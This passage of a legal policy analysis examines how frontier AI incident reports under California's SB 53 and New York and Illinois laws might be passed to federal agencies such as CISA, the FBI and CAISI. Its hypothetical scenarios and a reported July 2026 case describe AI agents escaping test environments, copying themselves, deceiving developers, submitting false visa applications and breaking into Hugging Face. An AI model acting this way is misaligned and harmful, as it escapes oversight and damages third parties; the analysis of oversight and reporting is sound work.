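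| Contents | Date, reasons, short statement, internal use | Same four items | Date, reasons, short statement; the state's form also includes internal use |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Internal-use summaries (large developers) | Every three months, or a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or a schedule the agency agrees to |
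| Named contacts (large developers) | None required | Three, renewed every two years | Three, renewed every year |
| Employee disclosures to a federal authority | Protected | No provision in the act | Protected |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can face that penalty | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
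| First annual report on incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

The annual reports will not help a federal responder much. They contain anonymised, aggregated information, and each state sends its report to its own governor and legislators.

### What three filings mean for a federal reader

In 2027, four state offices could receive reports of a single incident, two of them in Illinois. In version B, if the developer learns about the patient 24 days after the first alert and all three laws apply, it must report to New York and Illinois by day 27 and to California by day 39. A federal agency that heard only from California could learn of the incident 12 days later than one that heard from New York or Illinois, even if the developer and its servers were in California.

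Companies will probably write one report and send it to all three states within 72 hours, because it would be hard to explain to Cal OES why New York officials knew about a Californian company's escaped agent almost two weeks earlier. If this becomes normal practice, California's 15-day deadline will matter mainly for models with little connection to the other two states. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to match the faster deadline.

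When more states receive a report, it is also more likely that one will pass it on to the federal government, since each has the power to share what it receives. But the reports can be hard to match, because the three laws do not provide for a shared incident number and a developer does not have to mention its filings in other states. Amendments are optional, so a developer could correct its report in one state but not in another. A federal analyst might then have an Illinois report of one escaped agent and a California report of two, with slightly different dates and no model name in either, and have to work out whether they describe the same incident.

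The quickest way to find out would be to ask the developer. New York and Illinois should have a contact on file for a large developer, but their published lists of developers will leave out the contact details. A federal official who had received only California's report would have to know to ask New York or Illinois for them.

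## How a state may pass a report to the federal government

Once a developer has reported a critical safety incident in California, Cal OES or the Attorney General "may transmit" the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies under Section 22757.13(e) of the state's Business and Professions Code, which CounselStack reproduces. They may also transmit reports from covered employees, the safety staff whom SB 53 protects when they raise concerns. The statute does not require either office to share a report with anyone, although CalMatters (2025) wrote when the law was new that legislators and Newsom would receive the incident reports, possibly with redactions.

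In practice, Cal OES holds most of the power to pass reports to the federal government. Developers file only with Cal OES, so the Attorney General can forward a developer's report only if Cal OES has shared it. Employees' reports can go straight to the Attorney General.

When they transmit a report, both offices must "strongly consider" any risks related to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. Because the provision is about risks that arise "when transmitting reports", it reads most naturally as a warning about the dangers of sending them. It does not require officials to consider the dangers of not sending a report. An official could still consider all of the listed risks and send the report, and public safety and national security could even be reasons to do so.

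### What the provision leaves out

Subdivision (e) is only two sentences long, and much of what a responder would want from it is missing:

- A duty to transmit. Cal OES must review every developer's report, but it can read one, find it alarming and send it to nobody.
- A deadline. Cal OES could forward a report within the hour, before it has finished its own review. It could also wait six months.
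- A named federal recipient. "The federal government" could mean the FBI, CISA or any other federal office, so a state official has to choose one, perhaps at night and for an incident unlike any the state has handled.
- A severity test. Fifty-one deaths and one minor injury leave Cal OES with the same discretion.
- A requirement to tell the developer. A company may first learn that a federal agency has its report when the agency calls. The state does not have to tell an employee that it has forwarded her report either.

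The two offices also don't have to record a decision to keep a report, or give a reason for it.

The power over employee reports does provide a route to the federal government in version A of the earlier example, in which an agent escapes and nobody is hurt. If the worried safety engineer warns the Attorney General, the Attorney General may pass her report to a federal agency. The state must consider certain risks before sharing the report, but these do not include the risk of exposing her to her employer.

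If the developer itself filed a voluntary report on version A, the legal position would be less clear. The power to transmit reports and the exemption from public-records requests both apply to reports of critical safety incidents, and version A probably isn't one. Cal OES would most likely keep the report confidential anyway, but a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against relying on that.

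### Internal-use summaries

SB 53 probably does not allow Cal OES to send internal-use summaries to a federal agency. The power to transmit covers incident reports and employee reports, but not internal-use documents. The next subdivision, which exempts documents from public-records requests, covers both kinds of report and internal-use assessments. Courts often treat such an omission as deliberate. Cal OES must also limit access to "only personnel with a specific need to know the information".

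A careful official would probably refuse to share a summary with a federal agency, because the need-to-know rule limits who may see a document but does not authorize sending it. The argument for sharing is that the rule refers to "personnel", not "state personnel", and a federal analyst searching for an escaped model could have as specific a need as any state official. SB 53 also does not expressly forbid sharing a summary.

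The same limit could be read to cover incident reports, because it applies to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". The filing for version B, in which the escaped agent injures a hospital patient, would state that the incident involved internal use. The better reading is that the limit applies only to the summaries, since it appears in the subdivision about them and the power to transmit incident reports has no exception for internal use. A cautious official might still hold the report back.

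Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of what states learn from internal-use assessments. They think these assessments may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security. A summary might describe a surprising advance in automated AI research, or deceptive behaviour that fell short of a reportable incident. States often lack the expertise, resources and political legitimacy to deal with such matters, and Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead. They also argue that most of the burden comes from producing the information, so a state that then keeps it to itself gives up most of the benefit.

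Arnold and Llerena argue persuasively for the value of the summaries, but sharing them could change what companies write. They also warn that a company has a reason to skip risk assessments, or do them less rigorously, if the law requires it to report them without setting a minimum standard. SB 53 leaves large developers considerable freedom over their assessments, so a developer that expected federal officials to read its summary might assess less or put less in the summary.

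### Broader sharing in New York, narrower in Illinois

New York's law removes the restriction that Arnold and Llerena criticise. It lets the state's new AI office send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". It would be odd to read that phrase as excluding federal agencies, though it does not mention the federal government. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also describes the recipients broadly, as other governmental agencies.

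New York also directs its officials to consider reasons to share a report, such as the severity of the incident, potential ongoing risks, legal obligations and the need to coordinate with other agencies. They may consider trade secrets and other risks of sharing, but don't have to. The law doesn't require New York's office to send anything to the federal government. The closest requirement is that the office consider sending reports and summaries to the state's Attorney General.

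A large developer covered by both laws will have to send summaries to California and New York, so a federal agency might get from New York what California cannot send. But New York's law could exclude a model still in testing that runs on servers in California and is used only by staff there. California's restriction would then matter most for unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

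The Illinois General Assembly copied California's wording closely but left out employee reports. An Illinois employee can still go directly to a federal authority. The two Illinois offices that receive a developer's report may each transmit it to the federal government, so neither can block it alone.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may transmit | Cal OES or the Attorney General | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency or the Attorney General |
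| Wording that covers federal agencies | "the federal government" | "other governmental entities" | "the federal government" |
| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal-use summaries | Not included | Yes | Not included |
| Employee reports | Yes | Not included | Not included |
| Trade secrets and other risks of sharing | Must strongly consider | May consider | Must strongly consider |
| Severity and ongoing risk | Not mentioned | Listed as factors | Not mentioned |
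| Duty or deadline to inform a federal agency | None | None | None |

### Existing links with federal agencies

Cal OES does not appear to have published a procedure for sending SB 53 reports to federal agencies, or an agreement with any of them. The web page that hosts the portal, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, has instructions for developers and the public for submitting reports but lists no federal recipient. Cal OES may have an arrangement that it keeps private for security reasons. If it has none, the state will have to send the first report to a federal agency through channels that it set up for other purposes.

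The most useful of these is probably Cal-CSIC itself. Its founding statute, section 8586.5 of the Government Code, which FindLaw publishes, gives seats at the centre to the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI, the Secret Service and the Coast Guard. It also requires Cal-CSIC to work closely with Homeland Security's National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center, whose work CISA has since taken over, and to share cyber threat information it receives from private companies. Cal-CSIC, the part of Cal OES that hosts the SB 53 portal, therefore already has a legal duty to work with the federal government.

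It is less clear how active the federal members are. An undated article in Techwire, a trade publication, lists representatives of the FBI and Homeland Security among Cal-CSIC's partners, but Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* describes the centre as a collaboration that includes the state's technology department, military department and highway patrol.

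Having a federal representative at Cal-CSIC also does not determine who may open the portal. If an FBI representative at the centre reads a developer's report, it is unclear whether Cal OES has "transmitted" it. Cal OES might treat the representative as a colleague, and the FBI would then have the report without anyone having weighed the risks of sharing it. Or Cal OES might restrict the portal to its own staff, and the FBI would not see the report until someone decided to send it.

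Cal-CSIC's duty to share cyber threat information could matter in version B, because the escaped agent's methods and the addresses of its rented servers are that kind of information. Cal-CSIC arguably has to share them with CISA even if Cal OES doesn't pass on the report, although it must preserve business confidentiality. Sharing the report itself probably remains discretionary, because courts usually prefer a specific rule, such as SB 53's "may transmit", to a general one. The duty would require much less sharing after an incident that isn't a cyberattack, such as a model helping someone to make a pathogen.

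For that kind of case, the State Threat Assessment Center may be the better link. It is the state's fusion centre, where police and intelligence analysts from different levels of government share information about threats. Cal OES's *Homeland Security* page lists it in the same division as Cal-CSIC, so the two could share a report quickly. Techwire reports that Cal-CSIC's initial response to a cyber incident may also come through one of five regional fusion centres. In version B, the first official to talk to the hospital might therefore come from a regional centre and know nothing about the developer's filing.

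Cal-CSIC also offers California's public bodies free enrolment in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network where state and local governments exchange cyber warnings. The network has so many members that it would be unsuitable for confidential reports, but it could be a good way to warn county hospitals about an AI agent that has already disabled one hospital's records.

SB 53 does not require the staff who handle reports to hold federal security clearances. They don't need clearances to send a report, since a developer's filing would not normally be classified. But if a federal agency classified what it then learned about the escaped agent, staff without clearances could not read it, and Cal OES might never find out whether the danger had passed.

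### A playbook that stops at the state line

California is adding another channel that could work against federal sharing. By 1 January 2027, Cal-CSIC must produce an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a set of procedures for exchanging information about AI-related cyber threats. The playbook must require companies that sell AI services to the state to share known threats and vulnerabilities in those services. It may let others share voluntarily. According to the California Legislature's analysis of AB 979, the bill that requires the playbook, its federal model came from a CISA-coordinated group in which companies and government agencies share information to respond quickly to threats.

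California's stricter version allows threat information shared under the playbook to go only to approved state employees and contractors, "notwithstanding any other law". If a frontier developer that sells AI services to the state reported the same vulnerability through both channels, Cal OES could send the FBI the SB 53 report but not the playbook submission, which might well have the more useful technical detail. It is unclear whether Cal-CSIC could share that detail with CISA if it had also learned it another way.

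### Confidentiality after a transfer

California's Public Records Act does not require state officials to release the reports they hold. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions, but none of the three binds a federal agency. New York's still covers a report after the office sends it to another governmental entity, but it exempts the report only from New York's own records law. Illinois's refers to the "Freedom of Information Act", which is a state law with the same name as the federal one.

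The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, subject to exemptions. The most relevant exemption protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from outside the federal government, including from a state. Since the Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, whether information counts as confidential has depended mainly on whether the company keeps it private. A developer's account of how its containment failed would probably qualify. The date of an incident, or the fact that a patient was injured, is less obviously commercial. Agencies must generally release the parts of a record that they can separate from the exempt parts, so a journalist might receive a heavily redacted report that still confirms the incident happened. If the report reached the FBI, the exemptions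 for law enforcement records might also apply.

Other federal laws protect some information more strongly. An early draft of AB 979 on LegiPlex summarises one of them, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act exempts cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from FOIA when someone outside the federal government shares them under its terms, and it bars their use in regulatory enforcement. The network addresses in version B might qualify, but a general account of a model deceiving its developer probably would not. The act's original term ended on 30 September 2025, so a state would have to check whether Congress had kept it in force.

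Another possibility is the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information program, which shields security information about critical infrastructure from FOIA when the submitter gives it to the government voluntarily and asks for protection. Hospitals count as critical infrastructure, so a description of the weaknesses in version B's hospital network might fit. A report about an AI developer's own systems is less likely to fit, because the developer may not operate critical infrastructure. It is also unclear whether a state could claim the protection for a report it had required a company to file.

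A federal agency could therefore probably protect most of the sensitive parts of a report, but California cannot promise a developer that the agency will. California could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance with a federal agency on who would see the reports and how to handle requests for them. SB 53 does not require such an agreement, and one would not override FOIA, but a written assurance of confidentiality should help the agency defend an exemption. Arnold and Llerena call for clear norms on confidentiality and note that the EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share information with countries outside the EU that have confidentiality agreements with them.

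### The annual report

It will be hard for outsiders to tell how often the state offices use their power to transmit reports to the federal government. SB 53 directs Cal OES to send its anonymised annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, but not to any federal agency. Depending on how the wording is read, the first annual report could be due on 1 January 2027 or later that year.

SB 53 does not require the annual report to include the number of reports that Cal OES sent to federal agencies or decided not to send. The annual report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, so a report from the public that nobody opened would not appear. If developers filed only one or two reports in 2026, Cal OES may struggle to write anything useful without identifying a company. It must also leave out details that would compromise trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety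 or national security.

New York's and Illinois's annual reports may be more informative. Both must include any changes to the law that the state office recommends and any other information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. An office that had trouble finding a federal recipient could say so in its report.

### Discretion or a duty

One argument for letting the state decide whether to forward a report is secrecy. A developer that trusts Cal OES may give it more than the four required items. If every report went automatically to a federal agency, the company's lawyers would plan for more readers and a possible FOIA request, and might cut the filing to the minimum. Extra copies would also give hackers more places to steal the details from. Another argument is that the state can screen out weak reports before federal investigators spend time on them.

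There is also a political argument for discretion, which lets a state choose a recipient it trusts and choose another if federal offices change. California's government is often at odds with the Trump administration, and Wiley describes New York's law as in tension with the administration's efforts to replace state AI laws with federal legislation. State officials might fear that a federal office would use a report against a company it disliked, or as evidence that the states should stop regulating AI. The federal government is also a customer of some of these developers.

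These arguments are strongest for an incident that is over. In version B, copies of the agent may still be running on servers in several states, so a delay of a few days could do far more harm than a leak. Cal OES is also poorly placed to make the decision, since it may have no one who can judge whether the agent is likely to have copied itself. A federal agency may not be able to judge this either, but the FBI can at least investigate across state lines.

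Discretion probably also makes officials more likely to keep a report than to share it. If an official sends one to the federal government and it leaks, she will have to explain whether she strongly considered the risks. Filing it away breaks no rule, and few people will ever know about it because nobody has to record the decision. The secrecy argument is also weak for the shortest filings. The four-sentence report in the earlier example contains no trade secrets, and it is hard to see what harm would come from giving it to the FBI.

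The state could be required to forward a report to federal officials within a day if people are still in danger or the developer has not regained control of the model, and keep its discretion over all other reports. New York's factors of severity and ongoing risk come close to this, but the office may consider them and still do nothing. Some other kinds of emergency report must already be passed to federal officials. A California duty would bind only California's officials, however, and they would still need a federal office willing to take the report.

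## Which federal offices could receive a report

Suppose Cal OES has read a developer's report and wants to send it to the federal government. SB 53 leaves the choice of office to the state, and there are five plausible ones:

- CISA
- the FBI
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models within NIST
- the intelligence office of the Department of Homeland Security
- the White House's new Super Intelligence Force.

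None of the federal offices that could receive an AI incident report appears to have published instructions for states on how to submit one. Arnold and Llerena argue that federal officials should get more of this information, but they don't name an office to receive it. A state would therefore have to use a channel that an agency set up for another purpose, and the report will fit best if the incident looks like hacking.

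### The FBI and CISA

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in 2016, assigns federal roles in responding to cyber incidents. The FBI leads "threat response": it investigates the attack, collects evidence, and finds and disrupts whoever is behind it. Homeland Security, through CISA, leads "asset response": it helps victims contain the damage and looks for others at risk. In version B, where an escaped agent disables a hospital's records and injures a patient, the FBI could seek warrants for the rented servers. CISA could help the hospital recover and warn other hospitals about the weakness the agent used.

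A state doesn't have to choose correctly between the two. Under the directive, whichever federal agency first learns of a cyber incident should quickly notify the others. But the directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, networks or the information on them. An agent that breaks into a hospital fits this definition. Other losses of control fit badly or not at all:

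- An agent pays for servers through an ordinary account and keeps running there after its developer tells it to stop. The hosting company has lost nothing.
- A model gets around its developer's safeguards and helps someone make a pathogen. Nobody has attacked a network.
- An agent submits false information through a public website, as Anthropic's test model did with its 20 visa applications. It had no need to break in.

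The FBI would still be a good recipient in the pathogen case, because it investigates biological weapons as well as computer crime. In the other two cases CISA would have no damaged system to repair, and the FBI might have no crime to investigate.

The FBI takes tips from anyone through its field offices, a round-the-clock cyber watch centre and the website of its Internet Crime Complaint Center. A state official needs no special agreement to use these, and neither does a developer that has to alert an authority under SB 53's 24-hour rule. The FBI then decides whether to investigate. Intent could be a problem, because the main federal computer-crime law punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers against its developer's wishes, perhaps no person intended the access. The FBI could probably still open a case, since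 at first it couldn't rule out that a person had directed the agent. But it might lose interest once it believed the developer's account, even if copies of the agent were still running.

CISA currently takes reports through an online form. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the agency released a new version on 9 November with more detailed questions, including whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. CISA also built in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so that analysts can connect reports that look unrelated. Federal civilian agencies must report their own cyber incidents, while everyone else reports voluntarily.

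Version B would suit this form well because Cal OES or the developer could describe the agent's methods in the terms CISA uses for human hackers. An agent that deceived its developer without breaking into anything would be much harder to describe on it. The nearest category might be "insider threat", which normally means a disloyal or careless employee. CISA helped write the October guidance on agents that escape their operators' controls, so it knows about the problem, but that guidance is voluntary and does not require anyone to file a report.

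### CIRCIA's deadlines and unfinished rule

CIRCIA would require some of these reports. Under the U.S. Code, a covered entity that experiences a covered cyber incident must report it to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened. A covered entity that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too small to count as a covered incident. Covered entities must also promptly send CISA substantial new information until they tell the agency the incident is over and fully resolved.

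None of these duties is in force yet, because Congress tied them to a final rule that CISA has not published. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024 and had 18 months by statute to finish it. It missed that deadline and a later target of September 2026. CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 11 November, according to MeriTalk. The text is not public, and it is unclear how far CISA has changed the proposal, according to Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

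So a developer in December 2026 has no duty to report under CIRCIA, whatever happens to its models. The proposal is still the best guide to what CIRCIA might later require.

### Whether CIRCIA would cover an AI developer

The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover most AI developers as technology companies, although CIRCIA was not written with them in mind. CISA's *CIRCIA Draft Regulations* (2024) would apply to any organisation in a critical infrastructure sector that is too big to count as a small business. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, and a developer with revenue above $500 million is well over the small-business limit. CISA interprets the sectors very broadly, estimating in its *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) that the vast majority of about 35 million legal entities in the United States belong to at least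 one of them.

Smaller developers could also be covered, because the proposal includes companies of any size that knowingly provide IT services to the federal government or sell software with privileged access to computing resources. A coding agent that customers install on their own machines might meet the second test. These criteria would matter more if CISA dropped the size test, as many speakers urged at its public meetings in June. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) reports that the agency repeatedly asked speakers for specific wording but did not commit to narrowing its definition.

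A covered company has to report only if it "experiences" the incident. In version B the hospital clearly does, and the proposal would cover it if it has at least 100 beds or is a critical access hospital, a federal category for small, mostly rural hospitals. It is harder to decide whether the developer has also experienced an incident.

The proposal defines a cyber incident as an event that actually jeopardises an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. To be reportable, the incident must also be substantial, for example by causing a serious loss of confidentiality. An agent that copies a secret model's weights to outside servers has arguably caused such a loss, and the proposal would apply "regardless of cause". The developer could reply that no outsider saw the weights, or that nothing happened to its systems without authority because it was running the agent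 itself.

It might also point to an exclusion for incidents that someone causes in good faith at the specific request of a system's owner. This exclusion mainly protects hired security testers. A developer that asked its agent to attack a practice network could claim the exclusion for the attack, but probably not for the escape, which the developer never requested.

On the broader view, CIRCIA would also cover version A, the harmless escape that developers probably don't have to report to California, because the proposed rule does not require an injury. It would not cover most cases of deception or any loss of control that leaves computers and data intact, so each law would cover events that the other does not.

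### What CISA would receive, and what it could do with it

A CIRCIA report would contain most of what a responder cannot find in the four items that SB 53 requires. CISA proposed to require, where the information is available:

- the affected systems, with technical details and physical locations
- the date the incident began and, if it is over, the date it ended
- the vulnerabilities and techniques that the attacker used
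- technical traces of the attack, such as network addresses, and samples of any malicious software
- the company's name and the phone number of the person who filed the report.

Companies complained that this is too much to collect in 72 hours. Fein and colleagues report that CISA replied that a company can file what it knows and add the rest in follow-up reports. Some speakers also worried that hackers could find unfixed weaknesses listed in one government database. CISA seemed willing to ask for less, so the final list of required information may be shorter.

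CISA could also follow up on a report, which Cal OES has no clear power to do under SB 53. The proposal includes formal requests for information and subpoenas that the government can enforce in court, so an official who received a vague report about an escaped agent could demand the missing details.

Once the final rule takes effect, the U.S. Code will also require any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident from an "entity" to give it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA must then make the information available to other appropriate agencies within 24 hours. A state government probably counts as an entity, since the proposed rule treats states as entities that can themselves be covered. If California sent a report of version B to CAISI by mistake, CAISI would have to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. CAISI would not have this duty if the report described a purely deceptive model,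 because no cyber incident would have taken place.

### Whether a state filing can satisfy CIRCIA

A company's report to a state office cannot replace the report it owes CISA under CIRCIA, even if the state forwards it to CISA the same day. CIRCIA has an exception for companies that must report substantially similar information on a similar timetable to "another Federal agency", but only if that agency has a sharing agreement with CISA. California's 15-day deadline and four required items would also fail the similarity tests. New York's and Illinois's 72-hour deadlines match CIRCIA's, but the exception doesn't cover reports to their offices either, because they are state offices.

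Fein and colleagues note that the proposed rule did not identify any existing state or federal requirement that would qualify. People at the June meetings asked CISA to align the rule with other reporting laws, including state laws, and the agency promised only to coordinate with its partners. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as saying that "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements. That work may produce agreements with other federal regulators, but these would not cover reports to Cal OES, which is a state agency.

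CIRCIA lets a company authorise a third party, such as a law firm or an incident response company, to file on its behalf. The statute's list of third parties is not exclusive, so a developer could in theory authorise Cal OES to send its CIRCIA report. Cal OES would still have to submit everything CISA requires within 72 hours, and the developer would remain responsible if the report was late. Few companies would use Cal OES when they could submit the form themselves.

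It is more promising for Cal OES to accept a CISA report in place of its own. The U.S. Code anticipates that a government body may expressly accept a CISA report in place of one it requires, and SB 53 lets Cal OES designate federal reporting rules with equivalent or stricter standards. CIRCIA has a stricter deadline than California and requires a fuller report. But it applies only to cyber incidents, so Cal OES could hardly accept a CISA report for all four kinds of critical safety incident. It might accept one for the weight theft in version B and still want its own report of the loss of control, which would save the developer very little work.

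CIRCIA might also help California keep its reports out of public-records requests. It exempts both compulsory and voluntary reports to CISA from the federal Freedom of Information Act and from state public-records laws. A state that submitted a report about version B through CISA's form could argue that the exemption covers the report. The provisions that delay CIRCIA mention compulsory reports and sharing between federal agencies, but not voluntary reports, so the protection may already apply. However, Congress was probably thinking of victims who report their own incidents, so a state would be wise to ask CISA first. CIRCIA would not give a report to the FBI equivalent protection.

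### The 2015 information-sharing law and the state network

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 can shield technical details of an attack from public-records requests, but it has never required anyone to report an incident. It lapsed on 1 October 2025. According to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*, Congress and President Trump revived it on 12 November 2025, but only until 30 January 2026. Whether it protects anything in December 2026 depends on later renewals.

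If the act lapsed, California could still send a report, because SB 53 gives it that power. The act's exemption from public-records requests would end, which would matter most if the state sent technical details to an office other than CISA. A lapse might affect developers more, because the act also protects companies from liability for sharing threat information. A company's lawyers may be slower to approve a call to a federal office if they are unsure whether that protection exists, and Cal OES may then be the only government office that hears from the developer.

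Federal support for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the states' network for cyber warnings, has also shrunk. On 30 September 2025, CISA ended its funding agreement with the nonprofit that runs the network, and the network began to charge for membership. Cal OES offers free enrolment in California, which suggests that federal money has not fully returned. A warning about version B might therefore not reach hospitals in states that have not paid, and CISA has lost some influence over a channel it used to fund.

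### Homeland Security's intelligence office

Homeland Security's Office of Intelligence and Analysis exchanges intelligence with state and local governments. Some of its staff work inside fusion centres, including those in California, and federal law directs the department to assign people there as far as is practicable. Cal OES could therefore give a report to a federal intelligence officer through the State Threat Assessment Center, possibly in person. The department planned to cut most of the office's staff in 2025 and paused the plan after police groups objected, so the centres may have fewer federal staff than the law implies.

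It usually receives suspicious activity reports, in which police or members of the public describe behaviour that suggests someone is planning terrorism or another crime. The report form asks for details that an escaped AI agent doesn't have, such as a home address and travel plans, and has little room for information about model weights. The form would suit the case much better if a person had stolen the model or was directing the agent.

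After receiving a report, the office may assess it, share it with other agencies or send a bulletin to other fusion centres. It has no duty to do any of these for an AI incident. It also has no teams that repair systems, and it normally leaves criminal investigations to the FBI, so it would mainly be useful for spreading a warning quickly.

### CAISI

CAISI probably has more staff who understand frontier models than any other office on the list. The Commerce Department describes it as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. That makes it a natural place to ask whether an escaped model can copy itself again, which Cal OES and a local FBI office are unlikely to know.

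CAISI does not seem to have a public channel for incident reports, and its agreements with developers do not appear to create one. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on safety risks. The announcement did not mention incident reporting, but the full texts are not public, so they could include a clause on incidents. A company already working with CAISI might also tell its contacts there informally, but it could choose not to, and CAISI has no power to compel an answer.

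A report from California would depend on someone at CAISI reading an email and choosing to help. CAISI's evaluators are not an emergency service, and they could test the model only if the developer agreed to provide it.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the accord

The Super Intelligence Force addressed its demand for immediate disclosure to companies, not states, and it does not appear to have published a form or phone number for reports. It has not explained publicly what it would do with a report or whether it wants the ones states already hold. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is Director of National Intelligence and could get information to the intelligence agencies faster than a state official could. The Force's recommendations, due in February 2027, might answer some of these questions.

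The White House accord of 29 September includes no duty to report incidents, and NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* describes it as nonbinding. One of the outside auditors it provides for might find an unreported escape, but the company would not have to tell a federal responder.

The same lawsuit shows that a state can learn things a federal office may not. California alleged in November 2026 that OpenAI had admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which the state said was more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI may have told the Force or CAISI the same thing, but no general federal law required it to. Most of these events were probably not reportable under SB 53 either, so the state's power to transmit incident reports might not cover them. The number became available to every federal office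 because the state put it in a complaint.

| Office | Reports it takes | Channel | Duty on receipt, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Suspected federal crimes | Field offices, cyber watch centre, online complaints | Notify other agencies of a cyber incident; no duty to investigate |
| CISA | Cyber incidents | Online form | Probably share within 24 hours; no duty to help |
| Homeland Security intelligence office | Suspicious activity and threats | Fusion centres | None specific to AI incidents |
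| CAISI | None formally; tests models by agreement | Contacts with developers | None |
| Super Intelligence Force | AI incidents, from companies | None published | None published |

CISA probably has a duty to share voluntary reports, because the passage that sets the 24-hour limit includes them, but CISA may treat the whole reporting system as not in effect until the final rule.

### Version B at the federal offices

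In version B on the slow timetable from the earlier sections, the developer gets its first alert on a Monday and reports to Cal OES 39 days later. Cal OES forwards the report to both the FBI and CISA the same afternoon.

The FBI could ask the hosting company to preserve its records of the rented servers and look for copies of the agent elsewhere. CISA could compare the agent's methods with other unexplained intrusions, but it would first have to get those methods from the developer, because SB 53 doesn't require the report to describe them. Neither agency has to contact the developer, and both could legally treat the matter as closed because the developer said it had shut the agent down.

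If the proposed CIRCIA rule were in force, a hospital that suspected an intrusion on the first day would report to CISA by the third. CISA would share the information by the fourth with the Department of Health and Human Services, which looks after the healthcare sector. Both agencies would know that an unknown intruder had disabled a hospital. If the developer accepted that it had also experienced an incident, its 72 hours would start no later than Thursday, when engineers confirmed the escape. CISA would then have its report by Sunday, 33 days before California's deadline. With both reports, an analyst could match the network addresses and connect the hospital's intruder to the developer's agent. If the developer decided that CIRCIA didn't apply to it, CISA would have only the hospital's report.

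It is less clear who would lead the response. For a significant cyber incident, the 2016 directive provides for a joint coordination group in which the FBI and CISA keep their separate roles. No comparable public plan appears to exist for an AI system that is out of control but has not attacked a network.

The federal offices would have much less to do in version B if the hospital had installed the agent itself to manage its records and had given it full access. If the agent then ignored its instructions and locked the nurses out, and a patient was injured, that would still be a reportable loss of control in California. But because the agent used access that the hospital had given it, the FBI may see no unauthorised entry, and CISA may see a faulty product. The hospital could argue that the agent exceeded its authority, which would bring the event back within CIRCIA's definition. Until someone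 accepted that argument, California could send the report to all five offices and none would clearly be responsible for it.

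## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Arnold and Llerena describe this as the first known autonomous cyber incident by systems not yet available to the public. Nobody was hurt, so the case resembles the variant of version B in which the hospital's computers fail on a quiet night and no patient is harmed. Cal OES has taken a public position on the intrusion.

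### From the intrusion to the public reports

- May: OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents, according to Mission Local.
- 11 to 13 July: The agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It could tell that an autonomous agent system had run the attack, but not whose model was behind it.
- 20 July: OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.
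- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) told the public, in a statement that it expanded on 28 and 29 July.
- 28 July: Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) described as an account of the first significant autonomous AI hack.
- 10 August: The Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack.
- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, published the results of their own investigation.

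OpenAI and California give different accounts of how the company found out about the intrusion. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's staff noticed something odd but did not understand it until they spoke to Hugging Face. The difference matters because a deadline that runs from "discovery" could start at either point.

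The outside investigators' work is valuable evidence of what the agents did, but it does little to establish when OpenAI should have told anyone. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

### Whether it was a critical safety incident

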